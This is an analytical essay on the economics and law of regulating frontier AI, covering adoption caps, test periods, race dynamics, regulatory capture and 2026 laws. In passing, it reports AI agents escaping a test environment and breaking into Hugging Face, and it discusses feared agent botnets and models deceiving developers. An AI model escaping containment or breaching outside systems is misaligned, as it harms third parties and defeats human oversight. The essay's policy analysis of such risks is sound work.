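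A cap that rises too soon is hard to correct, because a worrying result can only freeze the scale where it is. Callander's regulator, by contrast, could return to an earlier policy after a bad result. In the example, there is a 7.5 percent chance that the technology reaches a scale of 40 before the regulator learns that the scale should have stayed at zero. Keeping the cap's first steps low protects against getting stuck at too large a scale.

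### When learning justifies going faster

When evidence comes with time, that is a reason to go slowly at first. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, modelled a technology that spreads across many sectors of the economy while society gradually learns whether it could cause a disaster. They found that the best adoption path is gradual and usually convex, meaning it starts slowly and speeds up. The caps in the example have this shape, with increases of 10, 30 and 80.

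Their most surprising result is that faster improvement in a technology may be a reason to adopt it more slowly. This holds if the possible damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity. A more powerful technology then does more harm if it goes wrong, so it is more important to find out whether it is safe before adopting it widely. Companies adopt too fast if they do not bear all the damage. A single rule for every sector helps but generally does not produce the best outcome, so a uniform cap on AI use would probably be too strict for some industries and too loose for others.

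Gans (2024) reached a different conclusion by assuming that society learns about AI's harms by using it. Learning can then justify faster adoption, as long as adoption is reversible. In the three-date example, if the developer could scale back after a worrying result, an extra unit at date 1 would no longer put later dates at risk. The best scale at date 1 would rise from 10 to 22.5, and society's expected gain from 51 to about 61. If use also produced the evidence, the best scale would be even higher.

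Acemoglu and Lensman's advice therefore fits permanent harms that become clearer with time, while Gans's fits harms that people discover in use and can stop. Frontier AI can cause both kinds. Users are the people most likely to notice that a chatbot gives bad medical advice, and the company can then switch it off. But a company cannot withdraw a model once anyone can download its weights, the numbers that make up the trained model.

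Between these cases are technologies that spread one adopter at a time but that people cannot abandon once they adopt them. Laiho, Murto and Salmi (2025), in *Gradual learning from incremental actions*, studied many adopters who each decide when to take an irreversible step, while evidence from earlier steps arrives gradually. Acting now speeds up learning, while waiting preserves the option of staying out. Adopters left to themselves ignore the value of their experience to others, so each has a reason to wait. This is an argument against a strict cap where the harm falls mainly on adopters, because they may already adopt too slowly. It applies less well to AI developers, who gain by being first and leave much of the harm to others.

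### A test on some users, then a decision

A test period suits a release that can be reversed. Guerreiro and colleagues model a developer that can sell an AI algorithm in two periods. In the first period, it can sell to everybody or to a limited group. The more people use the algorithm, the better the chance of learning how much it harms others. In the second period, the developer either sells to everybody or withdraws the product. In the model, a developer without regulation releases some algorithms that society would want to test first, and when it does test, it includes too many people. This happens because it counts at most its own small share of the harm and tends to expect less harm than society does.

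A tax equal to the actual damage would correct this only if developers shared the regulator's view of the risk, since it barely deters developers who expect little damage. Even then, limited liability would weaken the tax, because a company cannot pay more than it has.

A tax on expected damage, collected in advance, could work if the regulator adjusted it to each developer's beliefs. But a developer that expected its tax to depend on its stated beliefs would pretend to be more pessimistic than it was, so the regulator has to charge everyone the same rate. A single rate is enough for the yes-or-no decision in the second period, when the regulator can set the tax at zero for a beneficial algorithm and take all the revenue from a harmful one. It fails in the first period, when the regulator wants each developer to run a test of the right size.

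Suppose a test on 10,000 people would certainly reveal the harm, and a test on 2,500 would have an even chance of doing so. If the information is worth 10,000 times the expected net harm from each extra tester, the best test has 2,500 people. One developer expects much less harm than the regulator does and would choose 6,400 testers, while a more cautious developer would choose 3,600. A tax that brought the first developer down to 2,500 would bring the second down to about 1,700. A limit of 2,500 gives the right size for both without the regulator needing to know what either believes, because each wants at least that many testers and so goes up to the limit.

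Guerreiro and colleagues prove that a rule with two stages reaches the best outcome in their model:

1. If the expected harm is small compared with the benefits, the regulator allows immediate release to everybody. Otherwise it permits only a test on a limited number of users.
2. After the test, the regulator either approves general release or orders the developer to withdraw the algorithm.

Here "best" means best according to the regulator's beliefs. If the developers are right and the regulator is too pessimistic, the rule holds back useful products, and the test will correct the mistake only if it happens to produce clear evidence. The result also depends on being able to withdraw a released algorithm. If the first release is permanent, the test has no value in the model, and the regulator should allow the algorithms whose expected benefits exceed their expected harms and forbid the others.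 Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit still works in that case because the developer can expand in further steps, and the regulator can refuse the next step.

The test stage resembles a regulatory sandbox, where companies try new products on a limited scale under supervision. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority introduced one for financial products in 2015, and more than 50 regulators have since done the same. American and German authorities run similar programmes for self-driving vehicles. The EU's AI Act requires member states to set up sandboxes for AI, but that doesn't mean every company with a risky model must use one before release. The British authority described its sandbox as a safe space where firms could try products without immediately facing all the normal regulatory consequences. Companies enter these schemes to gain some freedom from existing rules, whereas the sandbox in the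 economists' models restricts a company that would otherwise release its product to everybody.

Developers sometimes run such tests voluntarily. Guerreiro and colleagues cite Anthropic's Project Glasswing, announced in April 2026, in which the company released its Claude Mythos model to a restricted group to learn about the risks before a wider release. They recall that when they first presented their work, many people thought it implausible that a company would do this. The example supports their view that tests are useful to developers too, but it does not show that the test was as small, or the decision afterwards as cautious, as society would want.

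Limits are not the best policy in every model. Guerreiro and colleagues note that Gans, studying regulation across different technological paths, found that taxes set in advance can produce the best outcome, under assumptions that leave out private disagreement about risks. Gans also concludes that the right approach depends critically on how large the potential harm is compared with the benefits, and that rules should be flexible. Guerreiro and colleagues think that liability works well if developers know much more than regulators, largely agree with them about the risks, and can pay for the harm they cause. They associate liability with the United States and testing with the European Union.

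### Where the models stop

The speed limit and the two-stage test give the shape of a rule, but the regulator still has to set the numbers by estimating the chance of harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo's 2024 paper cites a forecasting study in which the 75th percentile estimate of the most extreme AI risks was about 100 times the 25th. In the example, a regulator would set a single cap of 60 if it put the chance of harm at 10 percent, and almost 7,500 if it put it at 0.1 percent. In their 2026 paper, Koh and Sanguanmoo judge with hindsight that the 2023 open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments was premature, since continued scaling had taught people a great deal without causing significant harm. They leave open where the limits should be, who should decide and how to enforce them.

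The models also have only one developer. If harms add up across companies, five developers that each stay at a cap of 10 bring the total to 50, far above the level the regulator intended at date 1. A regulator could divide one cap among them, but it would have to decide each company's share. More developers also produce more evidence, though Callander and Li found that competition makes that evidence harder for a regulator to obtain. A cap works better than direct control because a company will stop below it when its private news is bad, and a company that fears losing the lead has less reason to do that.

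Rival countries create a similar difficulty. A cap in one country delays the benefits there, but it does not prevent harm that crosses borders if a developer abroad races ahead. *Prices versus quantities across jurisdictions*, by Weitzman and a co-author (2019), extends the 1974 comparison to several governments whose pollution affects one another. If their uncertainties are independent, each government should still choose between a tax and a limit by comparing the same two slopes. This result helps a government choose the tool, but each government is still tempted to set a looser limit than its neighbours would like.

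Scale is also harder to measure than the models assume. Computing power is easy to count, but better methods let companies do more with the same amount. If companies learn to do with 10 units of computing power what used to take 40, a cap of 10 allows what the regulator meant to allow only after a reassuring result. To prevent this, the regulator would have to tie the cap to what AI models can do, which is harder to test. A fixed waiting period between AI models, which some heads of AI companies have proposed, is easier to check, but it ends on schedule regardless of what anyone has learned.

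Finally, a hard limit in these models is an infinite penalty, so no developer ever breaks it. Real penalties are finite, and a company that expects to earn billions from its next AI model may decide to pay them. A cap therefore needs a regulator that can detect a breach while an AI model is still in training and has the legal power to stop the training. Winter and Bullock's plan would help only with detection.

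## Whether AI developers have a self-control problem

The caps and test periods that economists have modelled restrain a developer that wants to go further than society wants. But in 2026, many of the people who build frontier AI asked for restraint themselves. They look a little like smokers who want a higher tax on their own cigarettes. In Levmore's account, the government acts as an intermediary for such smokers. If the likeness were close, developers' requests would be good evidence of how strict the rules should be. But a company can have other reasons to ask for restraint, and the right level of strictness depends on its actual reasons.

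### The requests of 2026

On 28 July, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta and other developers published an open letter called "Pacing the Frontier" (full text in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). More than 1,100 people signed it at first, and 1,324 had signed by early August (Willison, 2026). The signers wrote that companies might be close to automating AI research, and that society "may need the option to buy time". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing development, but did not ask anybody to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signers, said they did not want a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*).

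About 10 percent of Anthropic's employees signed, as did 3 percent of OpenAI's and 2 percent of Google's AI staff. These shares are small, but most employees do not train models, and the signers included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

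Amodei (2026) went further on 12 September, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." His reasons were the Hugging Face break-in and AI's growing role in building the next generation of AI. According to Miller (2026), in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed versions of the idea within hours. Musk replied, "Dario is right." Altman later wrote that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", as quoted in Free Press Journal's *We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity*.

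In November, Amodei published a second essay asking for legislation. On 30 November, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. They said they would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that gave up human control.

David Sacks, who chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers, doubted that these requests were sincere. In October 2025 he had accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. He meant that Anthropic wanted stricter rules because they would suit it. His answer to Amodei's September essay, reprinted in Townhall's *David Sacks Just Called Big AI’s Bluff* (2026), was "go ahead".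 He wrote that Anthropic and OpenAI led the field, so they could slow down without anyone's permission, and that if they insisted on their own regulatory framework first, people would know it was a bid for capture.

### A company that breaks its own plans

A developer with present bias would make a sensible plan and later abandon it despite having learned nothing new. Suppose a company decides in January to stop training if a model shows a dangerous ability. In June the model shows it. Continuing would bring in money at once, while the possible harm is further off, so the company continues and later regrets it. Although a company is not a person, its managers could well behave like this if their pay depends on the next set of results.

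If self-control were the whole problem, the regulator could simply hold the company to its January plan, much as a smoker's vote on Sunday could set the cigarette tax for Monday. The regulator would not need its own estimate of the harm.

Developers have written such plans. OpenAI's safety policy defines a "critical" level of risk at which the company has pledged to pause development until it has better controls. Nolan reports that several outside experts think the Hugging Face incident may have crossed that level, and that OpenAI has not confirmed whether it did. OpenAI did shut down the research model involved, and Altman said the incident had forced a pause in training. It is not clear that OpenAI broke its pledge, but a company that judges for itself whether it has crossed its own line has as much room for excuses as a smoker who has resolved to quit.

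A better test of a self-control problem is whether a developer would want the rule if it applied to nobody else. A smoker who wants help quitting would accept a cigarette tax even if other smokers didn't pay it. Anthropic partly passes this test because it unilaterally committed to admitting "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside the company with access like that of employees. Under Amodei's September plan, they would check the company's safety practices and report incidents, which is closer to monitoring the company than restraining it. Mowshowitz's *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* reports that the commitment has already slipped somewhat. Anthropic and OpenAI have let evaluators in but have not given them the full access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

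A developer with weak self-control would also need the government less than a smoker does, because evaluators inside the company can see whether a training run has started. The company could therefore sign a contract to forfeit a large sum if it breaks its plan. But the requests of 2026 were mostly for rules that would bind competitors as well.

### A race that each would leave if the others did

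The signers of the July letter wrote that each company and country was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) calls this situation a prisoner's dilemma, in which everybody would be safer if all slowed down but anyone who slows alone risks losing. Schelling's hockey players were in much the same position when deciding whether to wear helmets.

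The companies' actions since then fit this account fairly well. In September, OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models, at what it called a "real competitive cost". It also complained, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026), that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards. Republic World's *I Love Technology but I Love People More* reports that Anthropic delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks. Companies can evidently slow down alone for weeks, but it is much less certain that they could do so for a year.

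Sacks is right that the leaders have some room. According to Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), the best models with downloadable weights trail the best closed ones by about four months, so Anthropic and OpenAI could together slow down for a while without losing first place. But neither can count on the other to do the same. Sacks told them to agree not to build superintelligence and to stop pretending that antitrust law had to be suspended first. A week later, four consumers were suing Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google under the Sherman Act, the main American antitrust law, for allegedly agreeing to slow AI. According to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), the complaint relies on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordinating on pace would need a waiver. The lawsuit proves little, but it makes the legal worry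 hard to dismiss as a pretence.

How much a rule must do depends on the kind of race. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI’s speed?* describes a two-competitor model from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. If both competitors would rather pause and each only fears that the other will cheat, letting them check on each other may be enough. If the prize for winning looks large enough, each races whatever the other does, and a pause has to be enforced. In a third case, the competitor that is behind uses the leader's pause to catch up, so a rule for the leader alone achieves little. Evaluators inside every large developer would help show which case applies. If companies slowed once they could see that their rivals had slowed, mutual fear would have been the main obstacle.

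A small example shows why the first common requirement in a race can be modest. Let *s* be how much care a developer takes before it trains or releases a model. Care brings the developer 4 per unit, from fewer accidents and more reliable products, and costs *s*²/2. The developer also loses 3 for each unit by which its care exceeds that of its rivals, because customers go to whoever is ahead, and gains 3 for each unit by which it falls short. If *r* is the rivals' level of care, its payoff is

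4s − s²/2 − 3(s − r)

An extra unit of care is then worth 4 − 3 − *s* to the developer, so every developer stops at 1 unit. If a rule holds all of them to the same level, the 3 disappears and each does best at 4 units. The table also includes people outside the industry, who in this example gain 6 for each unit of care a developer takes.

| Common level of care | Each developer's payoff | Gain to outsiders | Total |
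|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the race) | 3.5 | 6 | 9.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 12 | 18 |
| 4 | 8 | 24 | 32 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 42 | 45.5 |
| 10 | −10 | 60 | 50 |

If we set outsiders aside for now, a minimum safety level of 2 gives the developers more than half of what the best rule would. The level also doesn't need to be set precisely, because they prefer any common level between 1 and 7 to the race.

The comparison with helmets is imperfect because a player can freely buy a better helmet than the law requires, while a developer that goes beyond a minimum of 2 still loses ground to its rivals, so no developer will. The minimum also has to cover the activity in which companies compete. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* (Constantin, 2026) points out that the EU has required testing and incident reports from the developers of the most powerful models since August 2025. But the competition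 lawyer Stijn Huijts notes that those rules generally leave out models that companies use only for internal research, which is where the Hugging Face incident began.

Competition can also reward care, which Amodei calls a "race to the top". He asks people who accept jobs at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice attracted them. Those companies then become much more interested in the practice, according to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026). If such effects cut the penalty for extra care from 3 to 2, developers in the example would take 2 units of care without any rule. But Amodei admits that this influence works best for the leading company, and that leading also speeds up the whole field.

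### Harm to people outside the companies

Once the effects on outsiders are counted, the best level in the example is 10 instead of 4. Developers will support raising the requirement to 4. They will oppose each step after that, and above 7 they would rather go back to racing with no rule.

A regulator also can't infer the size of the harm from the developers' behaviour. If outsiders gained only 1 per unit instead of 6, the best level would be 5, but the developers would support and oppose the same steps. A regulator that stopped where the industry stopped asking for more would come close to the right level if outsiders gained 1 per unit, but fall far short if they gained 6.

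The harms that developers describe would fall mostly on outsiders. Amodei fears that within 6 to 12 months a group of agents like those in the Hugging Face incident, but more capable, could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. If he is right, a rule's strictness should depend on the size and probability of that damage, not on how much delay Anthropic would welcome. But the forecast is hard to use. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) objects that Amodei does not explain how he arrived at it, and that OpenAI had deliberately switched off its product safeguards for the test.

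Sacks thinks the companies already have enough reason to be careful. He argues that they face heavy product liability if their models enable a damaging cyberattack, and that customers dislike unpredictable models. "If you can't control it, then don't do it," he told CBS News, according to Asianet Newsable's *Former Trump Adviser Tells Anthropic CEO To 'Step Aside'*. If a developer had to pay for all the harm it caused, its own gain from care would rise to 10 per unit. Developers may come close to paying for all the ordinary damage they cause. In a catastrophe, limited liability would weaken this incentive, and the victims might not be able to sue at all.

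A developer's position on liability is therefore a useful test of its motives. A developer that wanted to escape responsibility for harming others would offer to follow a safety law in return for protection from lawsuits. Sacks accused the companies of this in September, saying they wanted an approval process that "supersedes product liability". Amodei took the opposite position in his November essay, which Mowshowitz quotes as saying that complying with AI legislation "should not protect AI companies from liability". The terms Anthropic and its competitors accept when Congress negotiates a bill will be stronger evidence of their motives than an essay.

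### Rules that hurt competitors

Trump asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. The New Indian Express answers with *The Theory of Economic Regulation*, published half a century earlier, in which the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its regulation and benefits from it. A standard example is the old American airline board, which, according to Townhall, approved no new major carriers in 40 years.

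In AI, the suspected method is to raise rivals' costs. An audit costs roughly the same whether a company has a thousand customers or a hundred million, so a large company can afford it but a start-up may not be able to. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture a billion dollars over five years to act as an evaluator. If a law made every developer spend as much, 200 million dollars a year, few start-ups could survive. If Anthropic then earned an extra 300 million a year from their former customers, it would favour the law even if the evaluators never prevented an accident.

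Il Foglio adds that a restraint Anthropic has already adopted becomes an advantage once the state imposes it on everyone else. The article compares this with the economist Bruce Yandle's "bootleggers and Baptists", the smugglers and preachers who both supported bans on Sunday alcohol sales, and suggests that here the smuggler and the preacher are the same person. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei, its chief executive, asked everyone to slow down. But Karpf thinks an unregulated race is likely to lead to the worst outcomes, so he accepts much of Amodei's case for rules and objects to letting the industry police itself.

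The record on regulatory capture is mixed. Anthropic supported California's SB 53, a 2025 law on safety disclosures, when no other major AI company publicly did, and its co-founder Jack Clark defended simple rules with thresholds that protect start-ups. Altman and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, have written that standards should leave new companies and open-model companies able to compete, according to C5N's *OpenAI pidió que Estados Unidos lidere un esfuerzo mundial*. But Willison reports that Anthropic did not sign an industry letter supporting open-weight models, though it says it has never advocated banning them. He also reports that it wants a crackdown on "distillation", in which a competitor trains a model on the output of a better one. A crackdown would protect Anthropic's lead, and it might also keep dangerous abilities from people who would misuse them.

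A company might want regulation to cover all companies either from this motive or because it is in a race. Amodei favours regulation because it "covers even those who are unwilling to cooperate voluntarily", which both a worried competitor and a predatory one would want. Huijts distinguishes cooperation on safety, under European competition law, from limiting output or protecting established companies, and thinks that discussions of common standards may be lawful if they do not keep new companies out.

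Developers' reactions to the design of a rule can reveal their motives better than their statements do. If the government paid for the evaluators, or exempted companies well behind the frontier, a developer that wanted to burden small rivals would lose interest in the rule, while one that feared its nearest competitor would still want it. The exemption is the weaker test, because a company in a real race may also worry about a rival four months behind and so oppose exempting it. Who pays for the evaluators doesn't affect that worry, so a leader that insisted on every company paying for its own would reveal that it wanted to burden small rivals.

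Until somebody runs such a test, regulated companies' support for a further step is poor evidence that the step is right. Their support may even grow as the rule gets worse, because each step can drive out a few more competitors and leave the survivors better off. This is a variant of Levmore's incrementalism problem. Opposition is not much more reliable. Sacks is a venture capitalist, and investors in start-ups gain from light rules. The proposed rules may still be right, since companies can profit from good rules, as a helmet manufacturer would from a good helmet law. But the regulator has to base the level on evidence of harm, by testing models and recording incidents, and should treat the companies' support only as a reason to investigate.

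### Where the self-control argument does apply

Users of companion chatbots are a much better match for the smoker. These AI programs, such as those of Character.AI, act as a friend or romantic partner. A user may decide in the afternoon to stop at eleven that night and still be typing at two in the morning, because the conversation is pleasant now and the harm to sleep, schoolwork and friendships comes later. The user bears most of that harm, which makes it an internality. The company, unlike the signers of the July letter, gains from every extra hour.

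Parents have been prominent in the campaign for rules on these chatbots, which fits Levmore's suggestion that parents may form the interest group that asks for help on a young person's behalf.

The rules so far are mild. Since November 2025, New York has required companion services to remind users at least every three hours that they are not talking to a human. In January 2026, California added a similar rule for minors that also requires a reminder to take a break. Both states require companies to have a procedure for users who express suicidal thoughts. Character.AI went much further. In late 2025 it limited users under 18 to two hours of open-ended chat a day, lowered the limit over several weeks, and then ended such chats for them.

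Nobody knows the right daily limit on chatbot use for adults, and it surely differs between a lonely widower who enjoys an hour's chat each evening and a student who is failing a course. As with retirement saving, a single compulsory figure would suit few people. A law could instead require companies to let users set their own daily limit and to delay any increase by a day, so that a user who sets a limit in the afternoon can't raise it that night. Companies already record how long each person chats, so they could enforce such limits cheaply, although a determined user could switch to another chatbot. Regulators could also learn from the results more easily than they can with frontier AI, because there are millions of users, the effects appear within months, and users who have lived with a limit for a month can say whether to keep it.

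## How frontier AI rules change their strictness

Support from companies is a poor guide to how strict AI rules should be, so regulators need another way to correct the strictness as they learn more. By December 2026, California and the EU had rules in force for the most capable models, New York and Illinois had passed similar laws, and the White House had voluntary agreements with the leading developers. Most of these rules give companies much of the say over how much safety is enough, and companies must write down their plans, follow them and report what happens.

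### What the rules demand and who can change them

California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026. Its main duties fall on developers that earn more than 500 million dollars a year and have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. They must also report serious incidents to the state's emergency services office, usually within 15 days, and send it summaries of the risks from models they use only internally. New York's RAISE Act, which applies from January 2027, is similar but gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. Illinois will also require audits from 2028.

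The EU's AI Act requires more. If a model takes more than 10^25 operations to train, its developer must test it, reduce risks to society at large, protect it from theft and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers and order them to restrict or withdraw a model.

| Rule | Main demands | Who can change the level | What prompts a change | What the regulator learns |
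|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports | Legislature; each company, for its own framework | Yearly state review of definitions from 2027 | Incidents, companies' own risk summaries |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same, with faster reports | Legislature; state financial regulator, through detailed rules | Nothing fixed | Incidents, companies' disclosures |
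| EU, AI Act | Testing, risk reduction, security, incident reports | Commission, for the computing threshold | Technical progress, expert alerts | Test results, incidents, documents on request |
| US federal arrangements | Early access to models, internal safety teams, outside auditors | President and agencies | Not public | Test results, mostly secret |

Officials can legally tighten or loosen all of these rules, but they can change some much faster than others. In California, only the legislature can change the duties. From 2027, the state's technology department will advise it every year on whether to update the definitions that decide which models and companies the law covers. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* describes political institutions as very slow to respond to AI.

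Companies can change their rules much faster. Under SB 53, a developer may rewrite its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, so a careful lawyer would advise it to promise little. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic wrote a document to comply with SB 53 that is separate from its own safety policy, and he worries that companies will file one version for the law and keep another "for real". Companies could then weaken their legal obligations without a vote by lawmakers.

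Defenders of California's SB 53 see it mainly as a way to produce evidence. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) think the law eases the "evidence dilemma" of acting either too early or too late, because companies design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, and public bodies check the claims. They think California will still need better evaluators and fuller incident reports.

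The EU has the clearest process for making its rules stricter or looser. The Commission can raise or lower the computing threshold without a new law, unless the European Parliament or the member states object within three months. It can also apply the requirements for models above the threshold to a model below it, for example after an alert from its panel of scientists. A developer can ask the Commission to reconsider such a decision after six months.

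### Thresholds that stay still while the technology moves

In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year took less than 10^26 operations to train, and many took far less, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*. California's law sets the threshold for a frontier model at 10^26. Anthropic is still subject to the law if it has ever trained a model above that threshold, but the duty to publish a report with each new frontier model may not cover most of its recent models. The law has become looser without being amended, as Frakt warned can happen when technology changes.

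As training becomes more efficient, a regulator has to lower a computing-power threshold to keep covering the same danger. But if the aim is to cover only the few most advanced models, and the leading companies all use more computing power every year, the threshold should go up. The AI Act says the threshold should reflect the state of the art, and mentions better algorithms and more efficient hardware as reasons to change it. The Commission could probably defend a move in either direction.

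CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares American state bills with the EU's rules and companies' voluntary policies. It finds that governments broadly agree on the outline of regulation, but that disagreements over details such as definitions and scope have often blocked legislation.

Definitions also affect which incidents regulators hear about. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* explains that the EU's reporting duty for frontier models depends on one definition, and it is uncertain how much that definition covers. OpenAI did not report a May 2026 incident involving RubyGems, a library of shared software, and has not said whether it told the EU's AI Office about a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. LawAI thinks legal uncertainty may be part of the reason, and recommends a broader reading of the duty and stronger incentives to report voluntarily.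 California's definition is narrow too. A loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer counts only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Many of the near misses that regulators could learn most from would therefore go unreported.

### Federal rules that can change overnight

The American federal arrangements are the most flexible and the least visible. At the start of June 2026 the White House issued an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, that called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine leading models for up to 30 days before release. The order explicitly created no licensing requirement. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) reports that OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law a day later, and that Jay Obernolte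 and Lori Trahan, members of Congress from different parties, released a draft bill the same week.

The government soon backed the voluntary framework with legal force. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, and Anthropic restored them on 1 July. OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. An October article in Lawfare, a legal publication, called the result a licensing system in practice.

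Strictness rose and fell within 19 days, much faster than any legislature could have acted. But the government has not published what triggered either decision, so developers cannot prepare for the triggers, and nobody outside can tell whether officials loosened the restriction because they had learned something about the models or because the company had made concessions. The Center for American Progress argues that any attempt to restrict a model should come with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a way for Congress to override it. Disclosure would do the most for learning, because the next official could see why the last one acted.

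In September 2026 the leading companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a term the administration uses for all AI. Under a timetable that Reuters reported on 3 December, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX will form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, and minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. The commitments are voluntary, and a later president could easily drop them.

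A federal law would last longer, so a built-in way to change it matters more. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* proposes that the government test models itself at first, then gradually hand testing to approved private firms if a healthy market develops, while always keeping the power to step in. Under its proposal, federal law would displace state rules only in areas Congress expressly takes over, and only if the federal rules meet minimum conditions. Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed. A federal maximum would stop states from setting stricter rules and remove the evidence that differences between state rules would provide.

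### Laws that became looser before anyone had tried them

AI laws became looser in 2025 and 2026. The EU's duties for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as sorting job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI inside products such as machinery.

The Commission said it proposed the delay because the technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. This was new information about the standards, but not about how much good the duties would do. The Commission had also faced heavy pressure from companies and from governments that feared Europe was falling behind. Its original proposal would have started the duties once the standards were ready, with the two later dates only as a backstop. Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, which are easier to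 plan for but bring the same problem back if the standards are late again. The amendment kept the safety duties for the most capable general-purpose models. It also tightened the Act by banning apps that produce fake nude images of real people, a harm the public had already seen.

Colorado changed its law through a similar process but removed more of it. The 2024 version required developers and users of AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing and loans, and to assess the effects of their systems. Lawmakers first postponed its start from February to June 2026. In May 2026, while xAI and the US Justice Department were challenging the law in court, lawmakers replaced it with a narrower one that starts in January 2027. The new law drops the general duty of care and the impact assessments. It mainly requires companies to tell people when an automated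 system has influenced an important decision, explain a refusal and offer a human review.

New York weakened its law before signing it. The bill that the legislature passed in June 2025 would have forbidden developers to release models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul negotiated a version closer to California's law, without that prohibition and with much lower fines.

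None of these changes was a response to learning in Levmore's sense, because the duties had not yet applied to anybody. Colorado learned what companies with a stake in the answer expected the law to cost, but not how much discrimination it would have prevented. The new versions may still be better, since the old Colorado law was vague and hard to comply with, but the state could have tested that by applying the impact assessments to its own agencies for a year. The changes also show that AI rules can still be loosened as well as tightened, because opponents can win when a law has no established beneficiaries and its costs are still to come.

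### If-then commitments

Companies have tried to write safety policies that become stricter as their models become more capable. Under an if-then commitment, if a model reaches a certain dangerous ability, the company must have certain safeguards in place before going further. The company does not have to pay for the strongest safeguards early, and people who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do when it does.

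A failure to show that a model is safe can trigger stricter rules. In May 2025 Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to its Claude Opus 4 model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. This avoids waiting for proof of harm, but the company still decides what evidence is enough to rule out the risk.

By 2026 the commitments were more about explaining decisions than about stopping. In February Anthropic dropped its promise to halt training on its own whenever its safeguards fell behind. It now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and publishes regular risk reports. OpenAI said in November that it requires a review before a model moves from research to use by staff and then to release, and that it had introduced safety cases, written arguments backed by evidence that a system is safe enough. Promises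 to assess and explain are easier to keep than promises to stop, but they restrain a company less.

Anthropic's policy has a threshold for AI that greatly speeds up AI research, which applies if the company either observes such a speed-up or expects one. Anthropic reached this threshold in November 2026, and told investors that it had done so because of what it expected from future models. A trigger based on forecasts can take effect before the danger arises, but outsiders then have to check a forecast.

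METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how far such checking currently gets. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, had access to internal data and published its overall conclusions freely. But Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative from the published report, saying it could help other developers speed up. METR was allowed to say where its findings depended on the removed evidence. Much of that evidence also had several plausible interpretations, so publishing it might not have settled the question. A regulator that could see all of it in confidence could judge better than the public whether a trigger had been met.

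Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* suggests three things regulators might watch: how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how a company divides its computing power. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, argues that the first two deserve at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance. Each could serve as a trigger in a law. For example, a stricter requirement could start automatically if AI's share of the research rose while oversight stayed the same.

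### Making AI wait before it helps to build AI

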